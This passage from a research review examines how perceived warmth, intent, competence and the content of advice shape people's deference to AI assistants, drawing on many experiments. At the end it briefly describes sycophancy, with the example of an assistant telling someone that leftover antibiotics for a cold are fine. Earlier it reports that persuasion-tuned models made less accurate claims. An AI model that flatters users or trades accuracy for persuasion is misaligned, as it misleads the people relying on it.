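so sending money pays only if *r* is more than a third. The other player's intentions largely determine *r*. Skill has no obvious role, because the other player's only task is to decide how much to give back. A participant could even have read "10/10" as skill at keeping the money. In a game where competence could do so little for the sender, it is unsurprising that competence had little effect, and the result can't show how people would weigh it in an advisor whose job is to know the answer.

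The view's more distinctive prediction is that a high skill rating should make people send less to an opponent, or at least raise the amount they send to an opponent less than the amount they send to a partner, because ability makes a hostile person more dangerous. Samson and Zaleskiewicz found no sign of such an interaction in the game (F = 0.07, p = 0.80), though a sample of this size could have missed a moderate one. People seem to have sent a little more for skill and a lot more for good intent, with neither effect depending on the other.

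Taking advice also differs from handing over money. Someone who reads an answer can check it, compare it with what they already know, or accept part of it, while a player who sends tokens becomes vulnerable to what the other player does next. Still, the game shows that people will act on a single sentence about an AI's intentions, at least when the AI can profit at their expense.

### Choosing between AI systems

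Earlier experiments, from before the release of ChatGPT, more closely resemble choosing an advisor. In *The effects of warmth and competence perceptions on users' choice*, Gilad, Amir and Levontin (2021) asked people to choose between AI systems that differed in perceived intent and perceived ability. More people chose the system that seemed to have better intentions, even when it was plainly less competent. According to *Winning Warmth in AI Systems*, an account from the researchers' university, Technion, the experiments had more than 1,600 participants, and the researchers defined warmth by whom a system mainly benefits because the systems were "faceless" ones such as search engines and navigation apps.

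In one example, people chose between two systems that recommend car insurance. Developers built the first "to help people like them" and trained it on data from 1,000 insurance plans. They built the second to help insurance agents make better offers, using a state-of-the-art neural network and data from 1,000,000 plans. Most participants chose the first, which is sensible if the second would steer buyers towards plans that suit the agents, since a buyer can't easily tell how far to correct for that bias. But the two descriptions may not be equally informative, because the mention of insurance agents is an obvious warning, while few people know how much better recommendations become when a system learns from a million plans rather than a thousand.

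Competence mattered more when researchers conveyed warmth through metaphors instead. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020) varied how warm and competent the metaphors made AI systems seem. Competence explained 34% of the variance in people's interest in trying a system, and warmth explained 4%. People also rated how positively they expected to behave towards the system. Warmth raised this rating by 1.20 points for competent systems but only 0.15 for incompetent ones. This is close to the reverse of the intent-first view, because warmth made little difference unless a system seemed competent. Warmth may have mattered so little here because a metaphor can give a system a personality without indicating whose interests it serves.

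In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) let 501 participants experience AI agents' intentions directly by playing Coins, a game in which two players move around a small room collecting coins of two colours. Under the standard rules, a player earns one point for taking any coin, but the other player loses two points if the coin is their colour. The researchers trained some agents to be selfish and others to take account of both players' rewards. They made half the agents clumsy by replacing half of their moves.

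In the first two studies, 200 people played with all four kinds of agent and said which they preferred. They favoured agents they saw as warmer, and one participant wrote of wanting to download a selfish opponent's code to erase it. Unexpectedly, they also favoured agents they saw as less competent. They preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the efficient selfish one, and this preference is the best support among these experiments for the claim that ability is dangerous when an agent has hostile aims, since an efficient selfish agent takes more of the other player's coins.

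In the third study, 301 people each played one round with one agent and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. The odds of choosing the agent roughly doubled with each unit of perceived warmth (odds ratio 2.10), while perceived competence had no significant relationship with the choice. Perceptions of warmth and competence predicted the decision better than the participant's score did. However, the agents never gave advice, and part of their skill was in taking things from the participant. An assistant's medical knowledge isn't a threat in that way unless someone has reason to think the assistant will use it against them.

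### Financial advice from a partner or a machine

In *The Trusted Partner for financial decision making*, Hermann and Alberhasky studied how people respond to advice. In the first of four experiments, 301 people in romantic relationships imagined inheriting $10,000 and chose between a riskier fund and a safer one. Their romantic partner or an AI "robo-advisor", a program that gives investment advice, then recommended the other fund, and participants rated how likely they were to switch. Because the advice always contradicted their first choice, following it would have meant deferring to the advisor, not just agreeing with it.

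People were more willing to switch for their partner than for the AI. Affective trust, which here included an emotional bond, a feeling of security and the belief that the advisor cares, predicted willingness to switch much better than cognitive trust, the belief that the advisor is skilled and reliable. The same pattern appeared in the last experiment, which used real investment funds. But a romantic partner and a computer program differ far more in emotional closeness than in most other respects, so comparing them is likely to make closeness look important. A partner also often has a stake in the couple's finances. All the money was hypothetical, and participants only reported what they would do.

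The second experiment included a better comparison, between versions of the robo-advisor with and without the name "Alex". People were more willing to follow the named version, and as willing to follow it as they were to follow their partner. Affective trust again accounted for most of the difference between the two versions. This counts against the view that people carefully assess an advisor's intentions, because a name contains no information about whom the advisor serves. It seems that a superficial cue can make people feel that a machine cares about them, at least enough to change what they say they would do with a hypothetical inheritance.

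### Good intent and friendly tone

All these researchers describe their results in terms of warmth or the trust that comes from it, but they studied different things. Samson and Zaleskiewicz told participants what the other player wanted. Gilad and colleagues told participants whom a system was built to help, and McKee and colleagues showed participants selfish or considerate behaviour. By contrast, Kadambi and colleagues prompted a chatbot to sound warmer, and Zhou and colleagues added greetings.

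Definitions of affective trust differ in the same way. Samson and Zaleskiewicz base it on the belief that the other party has benevolent intentions, while *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) traces it to warmth, empathy and emotional bonds.

Ratings of warmth often can't separate friendliness from good intent. To check that their descriptions had changed perceived warmth, Samson and Zaleskiewicz asked how "friendly" and how "trustworthy" the other player was, then averaged the answers because they were highly correlated (0.79). The participants had seen no friendly behaviour, only a statement about what the player wanted, so people evidently infer friendliness from good intent. *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2023) similarly found that AI systems seem warmer when their interests align with human interests. The experiments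 on intent did not test the reverse inference, from a friendly tone to good intent, which developers would exploit by adding praise and emojis.

Good intent may increase deference while a warm tone does not, but the experiments also differ in what they asked people to do. Most of those that varied intent measured how much money people sent or which partner or system they chose, while those that varied tone mostly measured ratings of trust or reliance on answers. This difference in tasks could explain why intent had larger effects. The imaginary coin game that Koch and colleagues used is a partial exception, since honesty was a better predictor of taking advice than friendliness was.

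To separate the explanations, an experiment would have to vary intent and tone independently while people decide whether to follow the same advice. In the antibiotics example, researchers could tell some people that a drug company pays the assistant's developer for each sale and tell others that it doesn't. Half of each group would also receive sympathy and a smiling emoji. If intent is what matters, fewer people should take the pills when told about the payment, and the sympathy and emoji should make little difference once they know about it.

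## The view that an assistant's manner matters less than what it says

On a third view, an assistant's manner changes how people rate it, but their decisions usually depend on its arguments and information, and on how convenient the advice is to use. Someone deciding whether to take leftover antibiotics, for example, may take them because the assistant's reasons seem plausible, or follow its answer because checking it would take too long, without thinking about the assistant's character at all. If this view is right, developers could make an assistant seem warmer or more competent without changing users' behaviour much.

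There are good reasons to expect an assistant's manner to matter less than what it says. Tone gives users little help in deciding which answers to follow, so they do better to judge the answer itself. Players in the trivia game saw only the opening words of a reply, whereas someone reading a full answer can consider whether it makes sense. Extra friendliness may also add little because assistants already seem friendly. In two 2026 experiments that compared a warm chatbot with a neutral one, people rated even the neutral one above the midpoint of the warmth scale.

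If the view is right, changing an assistant's tone should affect ratings more than decisions, and changing the content of its advice should affect decisions.

### Facts and style in political persuasion

The largest experiments on the content of AI arguments concern political opinions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 UK adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 language models. They instructed the models to change people's minds and randomly assigned a strategy to each conversation. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Deep canvassing, in which a persuader asks about people's own experiences and listens without judgement, is arguably the warmest strategy, but it did worse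 than the basic instruction. Tailoring the conversation to the user added only 0.43 points.

These results support the view, but they concern opinions rather than decisions, and they leave it unclear why facts persuade. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. One model produced more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information, and few people can assess 25 claims in a conversation of about nine minutes. Participants may have taken the number of claims as a sign that the model knew the subject. In that case, perceived competence accounts for part of the effect, and content and manner are harder to separate than the view assumes.

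### The flood-barrier budget

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang kept an assistant's arguments the same and varied its manner. The 407 UK participants read about a fictional city planning to build an automatic flood barrier. Experts had assessed the project's risks and recommended setting money aside for them, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. After questioning an AI assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, they made both judgements again.

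Each participant talked to one of four versions of the assistant, all of which used the same prepared counterarguments. The warm versions opened with a greeting that praised the question, such as "Great question", and added emojis. The tailored versions explained the arguments with analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies.

| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Switched from approval to rejection |
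|---|---|---|
| Neutral, untailored | 11.5 points | 41 of 68 (60%) |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 points | 39 of 72 (54%) |
| Warm, untailored | 4.0 points | 42 of 73 (58%) |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 points | 44 of 78 (56%) |

Of the 291 people who first approved the budget, 57% rejected it after talking to the assistant. Only 9.5% of those who first rejected it switched to approving it. People deferred to the assistant over the experts in every condition, and neither the warm tone nor the tailoring detectably changed how often they did so. But the experiment had no group that reconsidered without an assistant, so it can't show how many people would have changed their minds anyway. It also can't show that the arguments caused the switching, because the arguments never varied.

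Manner did affect confidence. The neutral, untailored assistant persuaded people most. Warmth alone reduced the fall in confidence by 7.7 points, after adjusting for differences between participants, and tailoring alone reduced it by 7.6, but combining the two restored most of the lost effect. The researchers suggest that praise may have looked like an attempt to persuade, that emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent, and that personal references may have clashed with a neutral tone. They did not test these explanations, and the pattern needs replicating.

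The experiment varied the warmth of the assistant's tone, not its good intent, but the trust ratings suggest that good intent may have mattered. The "competent trust" that predicted switching was measured with three questions about whether the assistant was honest, had integrity and gave unbiased information. These qualities are closer to good intent than to ability. Participants answered the questions after making their final decision, though, so some may have called the assistant honest because they had just followed it.

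### Who checks an answer

People often follow advice because they decide not to check it. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual multiple-choice questions, a chatbot's answer to each, and a button that opened a web search. Three of the chatbot's answers were right and three were wrong. Some participants saw plain answers, and others saw the same answers with "Amazing question!" at the start, emotional words and emojis in the middle, and a friendly offer of more help at the end. A browser extension recorded the pages participants visited.

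Checking depended mostly on the person. Eighty-two participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots in general checked less, and people checked more when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot. They did not check detectably more when the chatbot was wrong, and its warm tone made no detectable difference either. Visiting ordinary websites didn't predict better answers, perhaps because the researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict.

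These results fit the view, but the warm tone did affect people's answers. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that participants chose its answer were about twice as high if it was warm (odds ratio 2.05, p = 0.030). Yazan and colleagues think that people who had found conflicting information were swayed by its friendliness without noticing. Only seven participants mentioned warmth when explaining how they decided whether to trust the chatbot, and four of them saw it as a reason for doubt.

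This is the most direct evidence against the view, but it is fragile. The estimate for right answers was almost as large (1.93, p = 0.057), so the tone probably increased agreement with the chatbot's answers in general, not only the wrong ones. The effect across all answers was not significant (p = 0.077). People who saw the warm version were also not significantly less accurate when the chatbot was wrong. The analysis also adjusted for participants' ratings of trust and confidence, but they gave these after seeing the chatbot's answers, so the tone may have changed the ratings.

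Convenience can lead people to rely on a source they don't trust. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students criticised AI systems for invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics. They trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more. The researchers attribute this partly to the social barriers to asking an expert. Making the AI seem more competent might have raised these students' trust without much increasing their reliance, which was already high.

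### Donations after advice from a person or an AI

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, compared people's ratings of advisors with a decision about real money. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize to give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some did so with another participant, and some decided without a discussion.

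People rated the AI advisors as more trustworthy than the human ones (5.64 against 4.35 on a seven-point scale) and more rational (5.82 against 4.45). Yet the average amount they gave did not differ significantly between those who talked to an AI (£25.80), those who talked to a person (£28.30) and those who had no advice (£30.40).

The result fits the claim that better ratings need not change decisions, but it is harder to reconcile with the claim that information changes them. The AI advisors wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the human advisors. They also gave more facts about the charity and justified their recommendations more often. If facts and reasons changed decisions, these differences should have had an effect.

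A likely explanation is that the advice gave people little opportunity to defer. Advisors who suggested an amount suggested nearly the same one on average, £36.70 for AI advisors and £35.90 for human ones. AI advisors affirmed what the participant planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors, and almost no advisor of either kind challenged the plan. Someone who plans to give £30 and hears that £30 is sensible will probably give £30, whether or not they trust the advisor. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether people follow a trusted advisor who disagrees with them.

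Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, reported a result that seems to conflict with this one. They asked 2,302 UK residents to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about a problem with their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed GPT-4o's advice. The figure stayed above 60% even for serious problems and high-stakes advice.

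The two results are compatible because the researchers measured different things. Luettgau and colleagues counted how many people said they had acted on advice, while Maier and colleagues tested whether advice changed a recorded decision. The first count includes people who already planned to do what the assistant advised. As Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge, people may also misremember what they did or give the answer they think researchers want. In a control group that had only chatted about hobbies, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, so people can report following advice at a high rate without having a serious problem or carefully deciding to defer.

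Some of the 75.6% is probably real deference, because people were more likely to follow advice that surprised them, and they are less likely to have already planned to do what such advice suggests. The choices also differed, since advice about a person's own health or career is meant to benefit that person, while a donation costs them money.

Luettgau and colleagues also found that giving the model information about the user raised the reported rate of following its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. They suggest that this information made the advice more practical for each person. The flood-barrier assistant used the participant's background only to find analogies, and its arguments stayed the same. The difference between the two results fits the view, since tailoring seems to have helped when it could change the advice itself. However, an exploratory analysis by Luettgau and colleagues linked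 flattery to higher rates of following advice, which would count against the view if an experiment confirmed it.

### Why ratings and decisions can differ

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) studied advice from panels of AI systems. Each participant made 50 predictions of one kind: whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. They could change each answer after reading the advisors' predictions and reasons. Some saw a plain panel of three advisors, and others saw advisors with faces, names and a conversational tone.

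Participants rated the human-like panel as more useful than the plain one in the dating task (4.19 versus 3.30 on a scale from 0 to 6), but it didn't significantly change accuracy or reliance in any task. Agreement among the advisors made a much larger difference. In the income task, people who disagreed with a plain panel's majority switched in 84% of cases when all three advisors agreed, and in 44% when one dissented. The gap was 28 percentage points in each of the other tasks. This is good support for the view, because agreement among advisors can be evidence that they are right, while a face and a name can't. Some of the gap may come from the cases themselves, since advisors probably agree more often on clear ones.

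Trust and reliance can even move in opposite directions. In the flood-barrier experiment, people who said they knew more about AI reported less trust in the assistant's competence but followed it more. Researchers know less about how task experts behave, because 20 of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

Ratings and decisions can also differ because a rating changes gradually, while a yes/no decision changes only when someone's confidence crosses a threshold. Suppose a person will reject the flood budget if their confidence in the experts falls below 70. A fall from 90 to 80 changes the rating but not the decision, while a fall from 72 to 62 changes both. An assistant's manner could therefore affect many people's confidence but only a few people's decisions, and researchers would need a large sample to detect the effect on decisions.

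### Effects the experiments could have missed

A result that isn't significant may mean there is no effect, or that the sample was too small to show one. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, which are the ranges of true effects reasonably compatible with the data. The calculations use the published counts, averages and test statistics. The row for panels combines the three tasks.

| Comparison | Observed difference | 95% confidence interval |
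|---|---|---|
| Warm or neutral tone: switching on the flood budget | 0 percentage points | −12 to +11 |
| Human-like or plain panel: switching on predictions | +2 percentage points | −5 to +10 |
| AI or human advisor: donation | −£2.50 | −£7.90 to +£2.90 |
| AI advisor or no advice: donation | −£4.60 | −£10.30 to +£1.10 |

In the flood-barrier experiment, tone is unlikely to have had a very large effect, such as raising switching from 57% to 75%, but a rise to 65% would fit the data. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect on switching only if the true difference was about 16 percentage points or more. The donation experiment does not rule out that AI advice cut giving by about a third. Maier and colleagues also ran a Bayesian analysis, which can provide evidence that there is no effect. It found moderate evidence that AI and human advice led to the same donations, with the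 data about five times as likely if they did as if they didn't. The evidence that AI advice made no difference compared with no advice was weak, with a ratio of only 2.4.

Without tailoring, a warm tone made the assistant 7.7 points less persuasive, as measured by the confidence ratings. If everyone in the flood-barrier experiment had used the same threshold for rejecting the budget, the spread of the ratings implies that a difference of this size would have changed roughly 12 decisions in 100. The observed difference between the groups with and without the warm tone was about 3 in 100, but they included only 68 and 73 people who had first approved the budget, so the data can't rule out a difference of 12.

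Detecting small effects takes far more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in switching from 57% to 62%, researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group who at first disagreed with the assistant. To detect a rise to 59%, they would need more than 9,000 in each group. Hackenburg and colleagues had a large enough sample to show that tailoring had an effect of less than half a point. Effects of a few points can still matter because, as Maier and colleagues note, so many people use these systems that small differences in advice could change behaviour across a population.

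To show that tone makes no practical difference, researchers would have to decide in advance which effects are too small to matter and obtain a confidence interval that contains only effects that small. If the limit were five percentage points, neither experiment on switching would meet this standard.

Evidence about competence is a bigger problem for the view. In the meta-analysis of advice-taking experiments, people gave more weight to advisors whose descriptions suggested high quality, although a description of an advisor isn't an argument about the question. Defenders can reasonably reply that a description of expertise, unlike a greeting or an emoji, is information about how likely the advisor is to be right. But this reply limits the view to superficial style. The evidence on superficial style is mostly about friendliness, because none of these experiments on decisions varied how expert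 an assistant sounded while keeping its advice the same.

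## Whether the task decides which perception counts

Experiments support each of the three views, but their tasks varied widely, from trivia questions to games with real money. Perhaps competence matters most for some tasks and warmth for others. For example, someone may want a house price forecast from whoever forecasts best, but advice about a divorce from someone who cares.

Most of the evidence about tasks comes from studies that compare advice from algorithms with advice from people, and few of them varied warmth. They are still relevant because, if people think of machines as skilled but impersonal, the tasks on which they prefer a human should be the ones where they want more than skill.

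### Abandoning a better forecaster

Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgement over an algorithm's, even when the algorithm does as well or better. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied it in five experiments with 2,367 people. In the first, 361 participants played admissions officers at a business school. For each of a series of real former applicants, they read eight facts, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how well the applicant had done compared with classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts. Some participants first saw how 15 of the model's predictions had turned out, some saw how 15 of their own had, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their pay for ten more applicants.

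The model's forecasts earned an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for participants' own. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen their own, usually worse, results. Confidence in the model averaged about 3.1 on a five-point scale among people who hadn't seen it perform and 2.6 among those who had. Seeing their own errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

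Seeing the model perform gave participants good reason to expect less of it, but not to rely on their own forecasts, which were worse. In the largest experiment, the task was to rank US states by their number of airline passengers. People who had seen no results expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to place 17. The model actually placed 6 and the participants 2. Even among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 55% of those who had seen it perform bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

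According to Fiske and colleagues, people judging one another's competence usually forgive an able person's occasional slip, but these participants seem to have been less forgiving of the model. One reason may be that they thought humans were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, so a model's error could look like a permanent fault.

The task may also have mattered. Participants thought humans were better than the model at treating each student as an individual, but they saw no such advantage for states. Seeing the model's results alongside their own also put people off the model more in the admissions task than in the airline task. The published test statistics imply a correlation of about 0.38 between seeing both sets of results and rejecting the model in the first admissions experiment, compared with 0.12 and 0.15 in the two airline experiments. However, the model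 outperformed people by much more in the airline task, where their errors were almost twice the size of the model's, and this could explain the difference just as well.

### More weight for the same advice

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference by giving everyone the same advice and changing only its label. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, then advised all of them that it was 163 pounds, one pound below the true figure. Participants who thought the advice came from an algorithm gave it a weight of 0.45, compared with 0.30 among those who thought it was the average guess of earlier participants.

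The label had a similar effect when people forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 for the algorithm, 0.21 for people) and when they predicted how much a stranger would like a potential date (0.38 and 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the dating result, and on average the researchers wrongly expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

Romantic attraction isn't really a technical subject, so this result counts against the idea that people want machines only for technical questions. Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* mentions that results may differ because Logg and colleagues had people make judgements about others, while other researchers who found aversion had people make decisions for themselves. Participants who misjudge a stranger's taste don't bear the consequences. But this can't explain the aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues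 found, because their participants also made forecasts about strangers and US states.

Whether participants had seen the algorithm perform explains more of the difference. Logg and colleagues never showed participants how accurate the algorithm had been. In the earlier experiments, people who hadn't seen the model perform either preferred it or were roughly indifferent. When Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without feedback, 88% of participants chose the algorithm's estimate over another participant's. Only 66% chose it over their own, so some apparent aversion to algorithms may be overconfidence in one's own judgment.

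People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's without deferring to it too much. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that an algorithm had combined the estimates of 314 people, and told others that their advice came from one person picked at random from the 314. Participants moved 34% of the way towards the algorithm's estimate and 24% of the way towards the person's. Logg and colleagues calculate that the most accurate policy would have been to move 100% and 50% of the way. Participants therefore gave both too little weight, and the shortfall was larger for the algorithm.

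Both papers predate ChatGPT, and the algorithms in their experiments produced only numbers, with no greeting, sympathy or sign of whose interests they served. The results show that a label and a visible error can change how much people defer to a machine, but not whether a warm tone would have made the label more persuasive or the error easier to forgive.

### Tasks on which people prefer AI

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) tried to reconcile the two findings with a meta-analysis of 163 studies and 82,078 participants. It proposed that people prefer AI to humans only if AI seems more capable at the task and personal treatment seems unnecessary. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection as an example of a task that meets both conditions, and therapy as one that does not.

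The results fit this proposal. Qin and colleagues measured preferences with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Positive values mean that people favoured AI. When both conditions held, people moderately preferred AI (*d* = 0.27). Otherwise they preferred humans, by a larger margin (*d* = −0.50). The preference for AI was stronger in attitudes than in behaviour.

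The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* reports each combination of conditions separately. The table shows the average preferences after the researchers removed eight extreme results.

| | Personal treatment seems unnecessary | Personal treatment seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable than humans | +0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI does not seem more capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

People preferred a human when the AI fell short on either capability or personal treatment, and falling short on both was no worse than falling short on one. This counts against the idea that capability matters for some tasks and personal treatment for others, because a capable AI should then do well on some tasks whatever its other failings. The estimate for capable AI on personal tasks is less certain than the others because it comes from only 14 samples. Results also varied widely within each combination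 of capability and personal treatment. Even where the AI fell short on neither, Qin and colleagues' estimates imply that some new studies would find a preference for humans.

### Personal treatment is not warmth

"Capability" in this meta-analysis is fairly close to perceived competence, but it compares AI with humans and describes AI's ability at a kind of task rather than the ability of a particular advisor. A person with a cold may think an assistant less capable than a doctor but more capable than they are, so it makes sense for them to give its advice some weight if no doctor is available. The capability ratings also came from coders rather than from the participants whose preferences the studies measured.

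"Personalization" is much further from warmth. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) quotes Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, on people's "psychological need to be recognized as a unique individual". Either a caring advisor or an indifferent one with enough information might meet that need. According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, recommending films counts as a personal task. A good recommendation requires knowledge of someone's taste, which is closer to competence than to friendliness. This interpretation fits Luettgau and colleagues' finding that people reported following advice more often when the model had information about them.

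Another analysis by Qin and colleagues is evidence against treating the two as the same. Thirteen coders rated how much each decision involved emotions. People did not reject capable AI more when decisions were more emotional, which they should have done if they were rejecting it because they wanted warmth. Where AI seemed more capable, the average preference for AI was +0.18 for more emotional decisions and +0.07 for less emotional ones, and neither differed reliably from zero. Where AI did not seem more capable, people preferred humans by almost the same amount for both kinds of decision (−0.50 and −0.53).

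The need for personal treatment can also depend on who is judging. MIT Sloan gives the example of software that ranks job applications, which a recruiter may consider impersonal and efficient but an applicant may resent. The applicant may want to be seen as an individual, but may also notice that the software serves the employer's interests. Better personalisation would not remove this second concern, which is about intent.

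In another meta-analysis, *Rethinking AI aversion in tourism*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that aversion was stronger when AI was highly human-like, so making a machine more human-like is not an obvious remedy either. Aversion weakened or reversed in embarrassing situations, where people seem to value a machine because it won't judge them. A traveller with an embarrassing problem may therefore prefer an advisor with less apparent personality.

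The articles that Qin and colleagues analysed date from 2000 to 2022, so they reflect what people thought of older systems. Current assistants can ask about someone's circumstances and adapt their advice, and people may no longer assume that a machine will treat them like everyone else. When Maier and colleagues' participants discussed how much to give to charity, a fairly personal decision, they rated ChatGPT-5.5 as more trustworthy than human advisors. People may still want both capability and personal treatment, but think that AI offers both on many more tasks than before.

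### Judging advice and having to act on it

How people respond to AI advice also depends on whether they have to accept or reject it. *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, a research summary from the American Marketing Association, describes a meta-analysis that separated studies of decision-makers, who have to make that choice, from studies of bystanders, who only evaluate the advice. Bystanders showed no significant preference between human and AI advice. Decision-makers generally preferred human advice, but less so when the decision felt distant, for example because it had little personal relevance.

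This helps explain why Logg and colleagues found algorithm appreciation even though their participants had to make decisions. Guessing a stranger's weight for a chance to win $10 has little personal relevance. The result also fits Qin and colleagues' finding that appreciation is stronger in attitudes than in behaviour. Together, the two findings suggest that surveys and ratings make people look more willing to defer to AI than they are when the decision is their own.

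In the summary's example, people rate health plans from AI as highly as plans from humans, but are more likely to adopt a human's plan because of "perceived empathy and trust". If this explanation is right, warmth matters more once people have to act, and experiments that collect only ratings will underestimate its effect. But the reason could also be that a patient who has to act cares more about being able to return with questions, or about having someone to hold responsible if the plan fails. Studies of bystanders also tend to ask about the advice, while studies of decision-makers tend to ask about the advisor, so the two groups may have been answering different questions.

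Preferring a human can be reasonable. In *Human Trust in AI*, Irlenbusch (2026) reviewed economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 and concluded that people neither generally avoid AI nor generally defer to it. Irlenbusch notes that some resistance reflects principled concerns about agency and dignity. For example, a job applicant may object to automated screening because they want a person to decide, even if they accept that the software is accurate.

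### When the stakes are higher

People might want competence above all when a mistake would have serious consequences, and be more open to friendliness when little is at stake. In a student thesis at the University of Washington, *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, Su (2026) tested this idea on a small scale by showing 227 US adults a conversation between a chatbot and a woman called Anna. Anna asked either how to protect her online account or what to do about changes in mask-wearing on her bus. In the high-risk versions, she was an older woman whose passwords had been exposed or who faced a new outbreak. In the low-risk versions, she was a student who had received a routine security notice or whose local outbreak was fading. The chatbot gave its advice either in a precise list or in a longer, supportive message that acknowledged her worries.

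Participants rated their trust in the chatbot and, on a seven-point scale, how likely they would be to follow its advice if they were Anna. Cognitive trust again meant confidence in the chatbot's skill and reliability, while affective trust here meant the sense that it would listen and offer emotional support. The table shows how much the stated likelihood of following the advice rose with each extra point of one kind of trust when the other stayed the same.

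| Kind of trust | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | +0.46 | +0.73 |
| Affective | +0.29 | −0.06 |

Cognitive trust predicted adherence at both levels of risk, while affective trust predicted it only when risk was low. The difference between risk levels was statistically significant for affective trust (p = 0.011), but the apparent increase for cognitive trust was not (p = 0.092).

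Even at low risk, Su found no sign that supportive wording made people more willing to follow the advice. Su estimated that it raised stated adherence by a nonsignificant 0.04 points through affective trust and lowered it by 0.22 points through cognitive trust. Friendliness seems to have made the chatbot somewhat less credible, with little benefit to offset that. However, the two styles were not very distinct, as participants rated the supportive chatbot only 0.33 points more supportive than the precise one on a seven-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance.

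The link between trust and adherence is also weaker evidence than the table suggests. One of the questions about cognitive trust asked whether participants could rely on the chatbot for careful guidance, which is close to asking whether they would follow its advice. Su varied risk partly by changing Anna's age, and participants may have thought that an older woman needed different advice, not just more reliable advice. Participants also had no real account to protect and faced no real risk of infection.

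Other evidence conflicts with the idea that high stakes make warmth irrelevant. In Hermann and Alberhasky's experiments, affective trust was the better predictor of switching investments when people imagined inheriting $10,000, a sizable sum. Their measure included the belief that the advisor cares, which is closer to good intent than Su's questions about listening and emotional support. People with a lot to lose may care more about whether an advisor means well and less about how comforting it sounds. Neither study separated these two parts of warmth, so this is a guess.

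### An experiment that could settle the question

Existing studies compare machines with humans, or measure perceptions that the researchers did not control. Kadambi and colleagues avoided both problems and covered several topics, but their participants made no decisions. To find out whether the task determines which perception matters, researchers would need to vary an assistant's tone, stated intent and demonstrated accuracy independently, and repeat the experiment with several tasks.

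Participants could first watch the assistant answer 20 practice questions. Half would see it get 18 right, and half would see it get 12 right. The researchers could tell half of each group that the developer earns a commission when users follow the advice, and tell the other half that it doesn't. Within each of these four groups, the assistant would use a warm tone with half the participants and a neutral tone with the rest. In the main task, everyone would give a first answer, receive the same advice and make a final decision that affected their pay.

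The tasks should differ in how personal they are and how much is at stake. An impersonal task could be forecasting a product's sales, and a personal one could be predicting which of two short films the participant will enjoy more. Participants could then watch both films and rate them, which would show whether the advice was right. Researchers could vary the stakes by offering £1 for a correct answer in some rounds and £20 in others.

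If perceived competence drives deference in every task, the practice record should always have the largest effect on switching. If people judge intentions first, the commission should reduce switching and weaken the effect of a good practice record. If manner matters little, the warm tone should make no practical difference in any task. These effects would support the idea that the task decides which perception counts only if they differed between tasks, for example if tone affected film choices but not sales forecasts.

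Changes of that kind are hard to detect. Suppose about 60% of people switch when the assistant disagrees with them, and a warm tone raises switching by five percentage points more for films than for sales. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, researchers would need about 6,000 people per task whose first answer the assistant contradicted. A ten-point difference would require about 1,500 per task. Varying intent and accuracy in the same experiment would not raise these numbers much, because every participant contributes to the comparison for each feature. Asking each person for several decisions would reduce the number of people needed, but not in proportion, because one person's decisions tend to be similar.

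## Whether agreeing with users costs an assistant its authority

Deference is easiest to measure when an assistant disagrees with someone, but assistants mostly agree, as they did in the charity experiment by Maier and colleagues. Some of this agreement is honest, because many plans are sensible, but some is sycophancy. Sycophancy means fitting answers to what the user believes or wants to hear at the expense of accuracy or candour. For example, a sycophantic assistant might tell someone who wants to take leftover antibiotics for a cold that the idea is reasonable.

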